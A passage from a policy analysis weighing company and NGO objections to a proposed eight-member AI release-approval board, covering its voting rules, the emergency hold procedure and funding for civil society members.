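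The companies' best argument is that, when experts are split, a company could spend months satisfying the evaluators and then lose because two civil society members sided with two experts who had doubts. The limits that Sahoo and colleagues propose for vetoes, such as listed grounds and a right of appeal, would partly address this concern. The companies' other complaint, that they have no vote on their own products, deserves less sympathy because a vote would also let them judge their competitors.

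### What an NGO would object to

An NGO might start with the number of seats. Austin (2026) complains in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a handful of executives and officials make high-stakes decisions about AI without political accountability, and asks for representative, transparent and accountable governance. Four people can't represent everyone AI affects, and they would see secret test results that they couldn't explain to the groups that elected them.

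Rule C also gives civil society less power than it seems to. When all four experts favour a release, one civil society vote is enough to approve it, and the other three civil society members are outvoted but still share the blame. The amended rule, which requires at least two votes from each group, would help here too, because a release would need the support of half the civil society members.

The emergency procedure is also likely to draw complaints, because civil society members can ask for a hold but can't start one, even though people who work with affected groups may hear of harm before the experts do. Letting three of the four civil society members start a hold would address this, and the seven-day limit would contain the damage from a mistaken one.

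Money may matter more than any of these clauses. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) recommends dedicated funds to help civil society, researchers and officials from poorer countries take part fully, including support for travel and their own research. The four members would have to read evaluation reports, consult their constituencies and vote within 30 days, sometimes on several models at once. Without paid staff, they would probably follow whichever expert sounded most confident, and the five votes required from the eight would then depend on the four experts.
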